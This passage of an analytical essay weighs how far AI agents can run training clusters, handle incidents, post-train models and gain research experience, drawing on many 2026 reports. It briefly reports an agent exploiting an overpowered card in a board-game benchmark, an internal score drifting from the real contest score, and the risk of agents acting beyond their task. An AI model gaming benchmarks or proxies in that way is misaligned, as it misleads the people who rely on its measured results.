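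Separate changes to the same model could help tell these causes apart.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing experience | Show the model full records of long projects, including restarts | Better decisions about when to turn back, with the same rewards and tools |
| Rewards for finishing | Retrain it with equal credit for a well-supported report of failure | Longer exploration and fewer inflated claims, without new examples |
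| Poor set-up | Change only its tools, instructions or supervision | A large improvement without any retraining |

An easier way to run the last test would be to have a person check in once a day and give only general advice, such as to use real data or to try the second idea before writing. If the agents could produce a good paper with only that help, they would already have most of the necessary skill and would need only a manager with some judgement. If they followed the advice and still chose poor experiments, better supervision alone wouldn't solve the problem.

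Any of these tests would be more convincing if human experts took them too. Several researchers who know the field could each get the same question, the same budget and six days, and the original authors could grade all the papers without knowing which came from agents. If the experts also wrote weak papers, the short deadline would explain much of what looks like an AI failing. If the experts changed direction on the second day and found something better, researchers could compare their logs with the agents' to see what the agents missed.

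## Operating compute clusters and training runs

The agents in the shadow evaluations could repair crashed GPU machines, and those in the speedrun kept eight chips busy for up to eight days. But training a leading model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks or months, and companies employ specialists to keep them running.

The best-documented runs of this size are for pre-training, in which a model learns by predicting an enormous amount of text. Post-training then teaches the model particular skills and behaviour. In pre-training, software divides the model and its data among the chips, which complete a training step, exchange results and start the next step together. A single failed chip can therefore stop the whole run, and a slow one can delay thousands of others.

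Operators schedule a training job on healthy machines, then watch its speed and its loss, the prediction error that should fall as the model learns. When something breaks, they find the faulty machine or network link, swap in a spare and restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes this routine for a 65-billion-parameter model trained on 480 chips. The team kept four spare machines beside the 60 in use and had hardware problems almost every week.

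A crash destroys all the work since the last checkpoint. If a cluster saves every hour and crashes at random moments, each crash loses half an hour of work on average, plus the time to find the fault and restart. Saving more often reduces the loss, but each save takes time. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a laboratory whose staff at first restarted failed jobs by hand and lost a lot of training progress this way. A month later they had improved their software and shortened the gap between checkpoints, and a 123-billion-parameter run lost much less.

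### Two training runs on record

In late 2021, Meta trained OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3, on 992 chips. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and estimates that there were more than 70 automatic ones. For a manual restart, staff paused the run, tested the machines, removed any that seemed faulty and resumed from the last checkpoint. They removed more than 100 machines in all, although the run needed only 124 at a time, assuming the usual eight chips per machine.

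Training was also unstable. The loss sometimes diverged, meaning it rose sharply instead of falling. The staff found they could recover by restarting from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model. Choosing the checkpoint took judgement. They noticed that the loss tended to diverge when the signals in the model's last layer spiked and a scaling factor, which keeps very small numbers from rounding to zero, collapsed. So they looked for a checkpoint where the scaling factor was still healthy and after which the signals would shrink. They also tried a simpler optimizer partway through, but switched back when progress stalled.

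*OPT-175B*, a reference page about the model, estimates that the job was running only 52–59% of the time. Meta's next well-documented run, which trained the largest Llama 3 model (405 billion parameters) on about 16,000 chips, went far more smoothly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of that run. Meta had planned 47 of them, for updates and maintenance, and the other 419 were unexpected.

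| Cause of unexpected interruption | Number |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| GPU memory | 72 |
| Software bug | 54 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 |
| Unplanned machine maintenance | 32 |
| All other causes | 78 |

An unexpected interruption occurred about every three hours, yet the cluster spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so the average interruption, planned or not, stopped useful training for less than 17 minutes. The training loss was also stable, and nobody had to correct a divergence.

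Staff had to intervene significantly only three times in those 54 days in 2024, because Meta's automation handled the other failures. The automation was ordinary software that engineers had written for faults they already understood, so AI has little to add on the most common failures. People still have to build the automation and deal with the failures it can't handle.

Meta has since improved on these figures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a recurring job on about 32,000 chips spent 95–97% of its time on useful training, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips with eight to a server would be interrupted about 29 times a day, or once every 50 minutes.

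### Hardware fault, bug or unstable training

A chip that keeps running but computes wrong results, a fault called silent data corruption, causes more trouble than one that crashes. Such faults caused six of the Llama 3 interruptions, and Google estimated that they happened every week or two while training Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). The first sign may be a jump in the loss, which could equally come from a bug or from unstable training. Operators can often narrow down the cause by repeating the same steps on different machines.

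| Cause | Same steps on other machines | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty chip | Problem goes away | Remove the machine |
| Software bug | Problem returns | Correct the code or settings |
| Unstable training | Problem usually returns | Go back to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate |

Comparing machines' results to find faulty ones only works if healthy machines give the same answer each time. Normally their answers differ slightly because tiny rounding differences build up. Meta's engineers therefore wrote a version of training that one machine can repeat exactly, with the same data and arithmetic. If two machines then produce different checkpoints, one of them is faulty.

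Amazon uses AI agents for part of this diagnostic work. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system in which an agent tests the software for training a newly released model and traces any failure to its cause. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with sparse attention, had trained without trouble on texts of a few hundred tokens. When the team trained it on texts of up to 4,914 tokens on eight machines, it ran out of memory during the first step.

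The agent started with the logs from every chip. Each chip holding the last part of the model had tried to allocate a single block of hundreds of gigabytes of memory, more than twice what was free. The logs didn't identify the operation responsible, but the size of the request, and its growth with the length of the text, suggested an operation whose memory use rises faster than the text length.

The agent then ran a smaller test of one training step on a single machine, using only the model's first few layers and some long texts. The error reappeared in about three minutes, and it also appeared when the agent changed how the chips divided the work. These results ruled out communication between the eight machines as the cause, so the agent did not need to use all eight again.

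The agent then read the code and found the culprit in the sparse attention. When the software worked out how to correct the model, it set aside memory for every possible pair of words, including the pairs that sparse attention skips:

memory = (*b* × *L*) × (*b* × *n*) × 512 values, at 2 bytes each

Here *b* is the number of texts in a batch, *L* is their length and *n* is the number of stored entries per text. If *n* is about equal to *L*, four texts of 300 tokens need about 1.5 gigabytes, too little for anyone to notice, but four texts of 4,914 tokens need almost 400 gigabytes. A small run on an ordinary processor confirmed the explanation, and the formula exactly matched all 16 memory requests in the logs.

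That diagnosis was both very good and efficient. On another company's platform, engineers took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose a failure that had been escalated to them, according to Wen, Wang and colleagues. Crashes are at least easy to notice, but 32 of the 61 problems that Plumbline's agents found in five models were silent, and at least 16 of those were in runs that looked healthy from start to finish. In one of these runs, the software had loaded part of a model with its rows and columns swapped. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, then fell as it would in a normal run. A person approves the agents' plans and confirms each problem, so these results don't show how well the agents would do alone.

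### Rare emergencies and routine faults

Three serious interventions in 54 days is very little to learn from, even for someone who was there for all of them. Some problems are also new to everyone involved. In OpenAI's *Discovering the minutiae of backend systems*, a member of the supercomputing staff says that hardware suppliers routinely tell the team they have never seen its issues before.

Companies do few training runs at their largest scale and keep most of the records private. A rare exception is the OPT logbook, 114 pages of notes by the engineers on call, which Meta released so that others could build on the work (Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*). A mistake that leaves 16,000 chips idle for an hour wastes as much chip time as 400 TasteVal runs would use, so no company will let a model learn by trial and error on a cluster that size.

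Ordinary faults are common and well recorded. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance's monitoring system detected more than 44,000 failures in three months. Machines log nearly everything, so a company has a record of the symptoms, the commands the operator typed and whether the job recovered. Such a record is close to a ready-made trajectory with an outcome signal. Records of how a researcher chose a question are much harder to find.

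Companies have begun to use these records. Xu's *Reliability Engineering Challenges in Networking for AI* describes a system built on a year of incidents from three of Microsoft's GPU clusters. Its developers sorted the incident reports into diagnostic paths and wrote down the on-call engineers' experience as rules for an AI agent to follow. Researchers did much the same with the neonatal nurses. Some of the know-how is also becoming public. *What Broke & Why* (2026) catalogues failures in reinforcement learning for language models and indexes them by type of problem so that engineers can find answers quickly.

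Engineers can also cause faults deliberately. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that creates faults in running software, from wrong settings to simulated disk errors. It can combine faults and components in 3,623 ways, not counting cases with several faults at once. An AI company could use a system like this as an RL environment, since a program can check whether the service has recovered.

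This kind of practice leaves out faults that people haven't thought to inject and faults that don't appear on a small cluster. Plumbline's agents met one when they first trained a Qwen model on several machines. Every chip looked busy and no error appeared in the logs, but the first step never finished because one chip was still waiting for an exchange of data. So a model could get plenty of practice at routine faults and still have seen very few of the strange ones that people now handle.

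### How well agents handle incidents

The public tests mostly cover site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. In one of these tests, SREGym, agents using models from early 2026 correctly diagnosed 38% to 73% of problems and fixed 40% to 79%. They did much worse when the fault was in the operating system or hardware, or when several things had gone wrong at once.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) used stricter criteria. The service had to keep working under new traffic and after a restart, and the agent could not damage data or change anything outside its task. The best of ten configurations passed 64.3% of the time on 20 tasks. An agent with that pass rate would be useful if an engineer checked its work, but it would be alarming to let it work unsupervised. In a separate test of database repairs that Fu and colleagues cite, human administrators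 safely fixed 93.4% of problems, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest scores, from a test that injected about sixty overlapping faults in an hour. Agents earned equal credit for linking a fault to the right alerts, finding its cause and fixing it. The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100, against 33.5 for a fixed set of rules with no AI. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults.

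I put little weight on that last figure because each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes, the agents could act for less than two minutes at a time, and the test used two fairly cheap models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on a budget of under $8 per run. One of the agents did better in shorter runs with fewer faults. Still, agents often found the cause and then failed to fix it in time, a problem that tests of diagnosis alone would miss.

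These benchmarks use web applications such as online shops, and skill with those may not carry over to GPU clusters. *Beyond Microservices* (Scheinert, Becker and colleagues, 2026) found that fault-finding tools designed for web services did not work well on a system that serves a language model. Reports from real clusters are more relevant, though less precise. *ARGUS* (2026), written by engineers who run more than 10,000 chips, reports that they still rely on human expertise to confirm a root cause, but that agents cut diagnosis from tens of minutes to a few in early trials. Conventional tools are also improving. *CCL-D* (2026) describes one that ran for a year on a 4,000-chip cluster and could find the chip causing a stall within six minutes, which used to take hours or days.

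### Models that post-train other models

Agents have gone further with post-training. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher used what the company called a "fairly under-specified prompt" to ask Sol to find the right training settings, choose suitable chips, start the job and check that it was running properly. An OpenAI researcher said at the launch that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

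Jason Liu, who also works at OpenAI, later scaled back the claim. He said most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training, so Sol had to adapt them to a smaller model and run the job. He thought this saved two researchers perhaps two weeks. That is a real saving on a commercial product, but Sol was following a method that people had already gotten to work. OpenAI showed only a partly redacted prompt, so outsiders can't tell how much else OpenAI gave Sol.

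In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon had agents improve a training recipe themselves. The agents post-trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model over several weeks for a public contest in logical reasoning. In each of four rounds, eight identical agents started from the same working setup. One left it unchanged as a baseline, while the others each explored a different kind of change, launching training jobs and fixing failures. Another agent then read all the results and rewrote the search plan for the next round. By June 2026 the model had scored 0.86, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth among about 4,000 entries.

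The agents had an internal test to guide them, and for two rounds it tracked the contest score closely. Then it stopped.

| Round | Internal score | Contest score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the agents worked on equation puzzles, the model's weakest subject, and raised its internal score on them from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The contest score hardly changed. Giving equation puzzles less weight reduced the internal score on them without lowering the contest score. The planning agent concluded that equation puzzles were not limiting the contest score. For round 4, it asked for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the contest score.

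This is the kind of mistake that Reed expects a self-improving AI to make. Here the system noticed it, but the planning agent already had permanent instructions to trust the contest score over the internal one and to watch the gap between them. Without an outside score, it might have kept improving at equation puzzles. The gain in round 4 was also only 0.01, in a single campaign that nobody has repeated, so the evidence that the old measure had failed is much stronger than the evidence that the new plan worked.

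Before the agents started, people had set up the cluster, the data formats and the scoring, and had checked that a training run would work from start to finish. This matters for judging the agents' operating skill, because they were keeping jobs running on a system that already worked. Shi and colleagues have since run the same process on models of 120 and 550 billion parameters, but without a human result for comparison.

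PostTrainBench gives agents less of a head start. An agent gets a small model (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) that has only been pre-trained, and has to make it as good as possible at one benchmark. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in *Automating AI Research* that models trained by the best agents scored 25–28% in April 2026, while versions post-trained by the models' own developers scored 51%. The agents had the advantage of aiming at one benchmark at a time, but the developers presumably had far more time and computing power. Those agents used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are now several generations old, so the gap is probably smaller today.

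### From post-training to a frontier run

None of these cases involved a frontier pre-training run, where thousands of chips must stay synchronized for months and a wrong decision can waste much of the budget. The Amazon agents could try 28 variations and discard most of them, whereas an operator whose training loss diverges in the seventh week has only one run and must save it. Clark expects a model to train its successor from start to finish at a smaller scale before this happens at the frontier, partly because frontier models are expensive and depend on the work of many people.

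A software intelligence explosion would need such runs, since AI systems would have to train their successors, but it could tolerate some human help. Suppose each of the three serious interventions in the Llama 3 run had stopped training for 34.7 hours, the average time for an escalated diagnosis on that other platform. Together they would have added about 104 hours to the 54-day run, or 8%. If frontier runs continue to need serious intervention only that often, slow human operators would delay them only slightly. A silent bug that spoils a whole run would do far more damage, and Plumbline's results suggest that such bugs are common in new software.

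People would also have to keep replacing broken parts. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same machines solved only 22.7% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs. Many of the rest need a reset or a replacement. Spares can delay repairs, but if each of the K2 run's weekly hardware problems had permanently disabled a machine, its four spares would have lasted about a month. A software-only loop therefore still depends on technicians, or on robots that can do their work.

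AI self-improvement on existing hardware doesn't require making chips, so the difficulty of recording a chip factory's staff would slow only a later expansion of hardware. Technicians also wouldn't have to work faster as research sped up, because the number of broken cables and worn-out chips depends mainly on how much hardware there is and how hard it works. A company that already keeps its chips busy would need about as many repairs as before.

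Software faults, by contrast, would become more frequent. Twenty-eight of Plumbline's 61 problems were in parts specific to a particular model, such as its attention type or number format. If AI researchers produced new designs ten times as often, they would probably create new bugs nearly ten times as often, and someone would have to diagnose each one before the next big run.

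## Ways for AI to gain research experience

The logs of a large cluster already show what an operator did and whether it worked. For most other research skills, an AI company has to create such a record. It can record what its researchers do, train models on the results of research, or let models keep learning while they work.

### Recording researchers

In his Forethought essay, Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in a job record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, they produce 4,000 person-months of experience, or about 333 years (which he rounds to 300). He was thinking of ordinary jobs after an intelligence explosion, when he expects models to need no more data than people do. Today's models would learn much less from the same recordings.

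The recordings would also cover some research skills far better than others. Recording 1,000 people for four months would capture 333 years of work, or about 77,000 working days at 230 a year. Researchers debug code on many of those days, so the recordings would include tens of thousands of debugging sessions, most with a clear outcome. But if each person chooses a new research direction twice a year, they would capture only about 670 such choices, and few of those would have an outcome before the recording ended.

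Recordings capture much that papers leave out, such as failed runs and abandoned drafts, but they also miss things. A film of Collins's laser builders would have shown one of them filing the electrodes roughly, but not that the transformer's inductance mattered, because the builders didn't know this themselves. A recording also doesn't show why a researcher distrusts a result unless she says it aloud, and she may not be able to explain it, just as the neonatal nurses could not at first explain how they recognized an infection.

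Reed objected that even filming every employee at TSMC would take months, and that the first attempt would fail. The same objection applies here. If each round took four months to record and two months to train on and evaluate, three rounds would take a year and a half. But later rounds could reuse the earlier recordings, and a company that had learned to use this kind of data for one skill would presumably be quicker with the next.

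An AI company can also record its own staff more easily than an outsider can film a chip factory, because it owns the workplace. Davidson's biggest uncertainty about recording is whether businesses would hand over data that gives them an edge over competitors. An AI company doesn't face that problem with its own data, although its staff may object to training their replacements. Companies already pay people to demonstrate other kinds of work. For example, Davidson cites reports that OpenAI's Project Mercury paid former investment bankers to build financial models step by step.

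Transformer says raw recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods. A video doesn't mark where one decision ends and the next begins, or which decision made the project succeed, so somebody has to add that information. If an expert needed an hour to annotate every ten hours of recording, annotating 333 years of work would take another 33 years of expert time. Models could do some of the annotation, but they would be least reliable on the judgements the company wanted to teach them.

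### The supply of practice tasks

RL environments don't need recordings, but somebody has to design the tasks. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise severely limits the work.

One of McIntyre's projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. Designing realistic attacks takes skilled red-teamers, people who break into systems to find their weaknesses. McIntyre says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire" and warns that a company that tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

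The shortage may be worse for research taste. At Mechanize's rate of about a week per environment, 100 engineers could build around 5,000 a year. But only experienced researchers can tell whether a simulated research problem rewards good judgement, and an AI company most wants those people working on its next model. If AI systems take over more of the building, as Davidson expects, environments could multiply quickly, but their quality would improve less while experts still had to check each one.

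Money is not the main obstacle. Transformer reports that, by some guesses, AI companies use around 20% of their computing power to generate data, in addition to paying for outside data.

### Learning which papers succeed

Citations are a large, free record of which research other people found useful. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) used 2.1 million papers to build about 720,000 pairs, each matched by field and period. It then trained models, called Scientific Judge, to predict which paper in a pair had more citations. Each model reads the titles, abstracts and dates, reasons about them, and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

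In one case, the model had to choose between a paper on a training algorithm and one on generating practice instructions. It correctly chose the algorithm paper, reasoning that training algorithms stay useful while techniques for producing data change quickly.

Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. Random guessing would score 25%, as in Mule and colleagues' test of ideas. The skill also carried over to papers from 2025, which are newer than the training data, and to predicting which of two conference submissions had higher review scores.

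It carried over less well between fields. A version trained only on computer science papers gained 6.5 percentage points on physics, while the version also trained on physics papers gained 16.8. The computer science version still transferred better than Mule and colleagues' small model, which lost its lead outside language processing.

Famous authors attract citations regardless of the quality of their ideas, so Tong and colleagues also tested pairs of papers linked to the same professor, and pairs on closely matched topics. Training still improved the model's score by 8 to 12 points, so the model must have learned something about the work itself, though this could include which topics were becoming popular.

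The team then trained a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. It wrote several follow-ups to the same paper, and a small version of Scientific Judge compared every pair of them. Each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won:

reward = comparisons won ÷ (number of ideas − 1)

Three leading models then compared its ideas with those it had proposed before training, and preferred the new ones for 81.5% of papers. Another version was trained with an ordinary Qwen model as the judge, which had not been trained on citations, and the panel still preferred its new ideas 73.0% of the time. Most of the gain therefore came from learning to produce ideas that language models prefer, and citations added a smaller part.

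Nobody carried out any of the ideas. In the earlier case that Kanke describes, AI-written ideas lost their advantage once researchers tried them. When a model's reward comes from a judge of titles and abstracts, training also encourages it to write attractive abstracts.

### Learning from experiments

To reward a model for ideas that work, a company has to run the ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model proposes ideas in plain language, a coding model turns them into programs, and a cluster runs many of the programs at once and returns their scores. The two tasks were to improve the training of a 124-million-parameter language model and to improve a reinforcement learning method for teaching mathematics to a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

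The team used the scores in two ways. The simpler way, evolutionary search, leaves the model's weights unchanged. A program shows the model its most successful earlier ideas and prompts it for new versions that combine their strengths, as well as some completely different ideas. Within ten rounds, this raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the best result from a Stanford graduate class (68.8%). On the other task, it cut the training time needed to reach a target from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though people had already reduced it to 2.1 minutes.

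Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so the model could in principle keep what it learned. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 this way, with 128 ideas in each round of the language-model task. The average score of its ideas rose over the rounds, but the best score in each round did not improve.

The model learned to think less and suggest simple changes because a program that crashed scored zero, and complicated ideas crashed more often. Two common tweaks made up 51 of its 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 by the end. This is a bad habit for a researcher, since one excellent idea is worth more than many safe ones. Si and colleagues briefly tried rewarding longer thinking and penalizing similar ideas, without clear gains. They did not test whether the best ideas would help larger models.

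In *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops*, Naihin and Fallah (2026) used an experiment that needs much less compute. They had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model edit a script that trains a small language model for five minutes on one chip. They trained the Qwen3 model with SDPO, the method that models failed to reinvent in InnovationEval, so it could learn from the details of a failure as well as from the score.

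After 7,920 attempts, the researchers gave the trained and untrained models 50 tries each, without feedback between tries. Lower scores are better, and the unmodified script scored 1.056.

| Model | Best score | Improvement on the script | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3 | 1.032 | 2.3% | 1.122 |
| Trained Qwen3 | 1.028 | 2.6% | 1.060 |

Training made the model much better at avoiding bad changes but hardly better at finding good ones, which is similar to what Si and colleagues found. The trained model's lead was clearer when it could see its earlier results, with a best improvement of 3.1% against 1.7%. But Claude Opus 4.6, with no special training on the task and no feedback, had a best score of 1.015 and an average of 1.036. General ability helped more here than thousands of practice attempts by a weaker model.

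Many of those attempts taught the model little. By step 100 of 495 in training, about nine in ten of its edits were repeats, even though its feedback included praise for new ones. Its main discovery was that a smaller model beats a larger one if the smaller model completes more training steps in five minutes. The best size depends on the time limit, so the settings it learned could be badly wrong for a longer run. Naihin and Fallah do not report whether the trained model became better at other research problems.

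### How many experiments a budget buys

This kind of practice takes little compute only when the experiments are small. The 54 days of Llama 3 training that Meta documented used about 16,000 chips, or roughly 21 million GPU-hours. The table shows how many experiments of other sizes could be run with the same GPU-hours, ignoring differences between chips and the compute needed to run the AI researcher.

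| Experiment | GPU-hours each | Number in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Naihin and Fallah's five-minute run | 0.08 | 250 million |
| One language-model idea in Si and colleagues' system | 3.3 | 6 million |
| A full TasteVal run | 40 | 520,000 |
| An InnovationEval attempt | 3,000 | 6,900 |
| A run with 1% of the Llama budget | 210,000 | 100 |
| The documented Llama 3 training | 21 million | 1 |

The runs at 1% of the budget are probably the most useful for learning which gains persist at a larger scale. A person would learn a lot from a hundred of them, but in Naihin and Fallah's reinforcement learning setup, a hundred attempts would make up about six training steps.

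Time is a separate limit. Si and colleagues' training on the language-model task lasted 68 rounds, each with 25 minutes of experiments, so the experiments alone would take about 28 hours. If each experiment took a month, the same 68 rounds would take almost six years. More chips would let the system test more ideas in each round but would not shorten the rounds.

Companies can use small experiments to teach skills that don't depend on the size of the experiment, such as changing one thing at a time or repeating a doubtful result, and save large experiments for teaching judgement about scale. This would work well if a model could learn from a few dozen cases, as experienced people do.

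### Practice at a board game

Models can also learn during a task, without any change to their weights, by keeping notes and reading them later. Epoch AI designed EBR-bench to measure how much they improve this way. The benchmark uses the board game Earthborne Rangers, in which a player explores a wilderness and tries to complete up to 21 objectives. Epoch AI chose the game because it is complicated and obscure, so models are unlikely to know good strategies from their training.

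In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI had models play the same opening section of a board game 10 or 30 times. The models had the rules, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. At the launch in July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better at the end of 30 games than at the beginning.

The models' main tactical weakness was taking too much fatigue, a kind of damage that removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue a round and can play for about 15 rounds a day, while a random player takes 3.5 points and lasts about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points a round and lasted fewer than eight rounds, and practice didn't reduce the fatigue they took.

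The models also explored very little. A player chooses a deck before each game and may achieve twice as many objectives with the best deck as with the worst. Most of the games could be used for practice, so trying many decks would make sense, but every model used one type of deck in at least half of its practice games. The agents in the shadow evaluations likewise stopped exploring too soon.

Poor notes only partly explain the models' difficulties. The models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives when Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. So the models had trouble both discovering good strategies and following them. Similarly, Fable 5.1 knew about SDPO but could not get it to work.

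The results have since changed. To separate learning from initial skill, Epoch AI now compares two kinds of run:

learning gain = score after eight practice games − score with no practice games

According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the gain from practice was zero or negative for the models it tested in July. Each gain compares two scores, and each score is the better of two final games. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. The newest models therefore start from a higher level and also improve with experience. Longer runs of 18 games added little, so the learning seems to level off early.

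Some of the progress in scores came from exploiting one powerful card. GPT-6 Astra used it to get a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's page on Benjamin Ou, who works on the benchmark. The best human player had also found the card. Epoch AI has banned it because it wants to measure whether models can master the whole game. Finding such a card is a legitimate discovery in a game, but an equivalent find in research could be either a real breakthrough or a flaw in the test.

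Better notes probably explain part of the improvement. An outside audit in July found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were filled with anecdotes instead of strategy. Epoch AI has since seen more capable models take better notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes similar progress on unfamiliar video games, where Astra invented a shorthand for recording objects, rules and unfinished plans.

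### Carrying lessons from one project to the next

A researcher also needs lessons that apply beyond the problem where they were learned. *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI* (Jaiswal, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, tested this with agents working on six machine-learning tasks, from identifying leaf diseases to training a small language model. The agents wrote up each experiment in a notebook for its task. After every round, other agents read the results and updated a notebook for each family of similar tasks, then a notebook for research in general.

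Agents had 40 attempts of up to ten minutes at each task. Those with the shared notebooks did better on five tasks and slightly worse on one than agents with the same number of attempts but no lasting notes. One of the five gains was negligible, and the average improvement was 1.0%. Accuracy on cassava leaves, for example, rose from 83.1% to 84.9%.

On the cassava task, an agent found that slow image loading was holding up training, and it recorded advice to check for this before changing the model. An agent working on photos of dogs and cats followed the advice and adapted the fix to its own program, doubling the number of loading processes. This let it train for about 145 passes through the data instead of 86, and cut its prediction error by 9.3%.

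The agents also corrected rules in their notebooks. Averaging a model's weights over the course of training had worked well on images of dogs and cats, so it looked like good advice for all image tasks. An agent narrowed the advice after it failed on two plant-disease tasks. In another case, an agent recorded a crash as an invalid test instead of evidence against an idea, and the idea worked after a repair. In the speedrun, Grok 4.5 had wrongly treated an invalid test as evidence against an idea.

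Jaiswal calls the results preliminary. The agents with notebooks also used extra model calls to write the shared summaries. He selected these examples, so they don't show how often the notes were useless or misleading. The experiments gave clear answers within ten minutes. In the shadow evaluations, an agent that wrongly abandoned a good idea would have written down the wrong lesson and passed it on.

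Written notes can hold only what a model can put into words. Training the model's weights on experience could also preserve tacit judgements, but it currently takes far more examples.

### How much data a learner needs

How useful all these methods are depends heavily on sample efficiency. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that sample efficiency may have improved little in recent years, and that models have progressed mainly because companies trained them on more and better data.

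Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, whereas leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, about 50,000 to a million or more times as many. He thinks the gap persists after this general education. Someone who can already program doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another language, but companies pay hundreds of experts to teach a model each new skill, and the model may attempt every practice task hundreds of times.

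He answers several objections to the comparison. Evolution gave people a head start, but the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, far too small to store anything like a trained model. People also take in enormous amounts of sight and sound, but blind people and deaf people are just as intelligent.

Another objection is that human brains are simply larger than today's models, and larger models learn more from each word. Patel replies with the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the results of training runs:

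error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Suppose a company has split its computing power optimally between parameters and data. If it then makes the model infinitely large, the middle term disappears, and the company can reach the same error with less data, by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With Hoffmann's estimates of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, that factor is about 8.5, which Patel gives as roughly ten, so size alone can't close a many-thousandfold gap.

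However, the formula measures how well a model predicts the next word, and readers on Dwarkesh Patel's site point out two problems with this. People would do much worse than language models at that task, so it may be a poor basis for comparison. A small improvement in prediction could also produce a large improvement in a model's ability to learn new things from a few examples. Opus 5.5's progress within ten board games is at least consistent with the second point.

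Patel accepts that inefficient learning can still be worthwhile. A company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so it can afford an amount of practice that would be impractical for one person. This works best for common tasks, such as debugging, where a company can produce as many examples as it likes. It works much less well for rare tasks, such as choosing the successor to the transformer, because the field has made few changes of that size for a model to learn from.

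Davidson is more optimistic that sample efficiency will improve. In his Forethought essay, he distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm learned both. Researchers could therefore develop a better learning algorithm on some digital tasks, check that it also works on very different tasks, and expect it to carry over to new fields. They could also improve how models learn from notes and examples during a task.

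This would make Reed's argument much weaker if it happened early. But the plan relies on AI systems doing much of the research before they learn efficiently themselves, and one of Patel's readers calls this circular. Another reader replies that a slow learner could find an efficient algorithm through a search that uses a lot of compute. The reply is reasonable, because people can test a learning algorithm on small problems with clear scores, and models are already good at that kind of research. It is less certain that small tests would identify an algorithm that works at full scale.

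### Pooling the experience of many copies

Researchers each have their own experience and share some of it through papers and conversation, but Collins's laser builders show how slow and incomplete this sharing can be. Copies of a model can read one another's complete records, and a company can train the next model on all of them. In a reply to a reader, Patel himself says that the advantages of digital minds include the ability to train on vastly more data and to coordinate much better.

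Records of many researchers' projects could compensate for a model's slow learning. As a rough example, suppose 200 researchers have each seen 30 different large projects succeed or fail, for a total of 6,000. A model with good records of all 6,000 could need 200 times as many examples as a person and still acquire the same judgement.

A factor of 200 is far smaller than Patel's estimate of the overall gap. But his estimate mostly describes learning language and general knowledge from scratch, whereas a model that starts to learn research taste has already read the field's literature. Nobody has measured how many research projects such a model needs to see for each one a person needs, so it is unclear whether pooling would be enough.

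Copies of a model also have less varied experience than people do. Anthropic's nine agents soon converged on similar approaches when they weren't given different starting directions. Si and colleagues' model did the same after reinforcement learning. A thousand copies that run nearly the same experiment learn little more than one copy that repeats it a few times. Companies can give copies different instructions or use several different models, but they then have to pay for many experiments that look unpromising.

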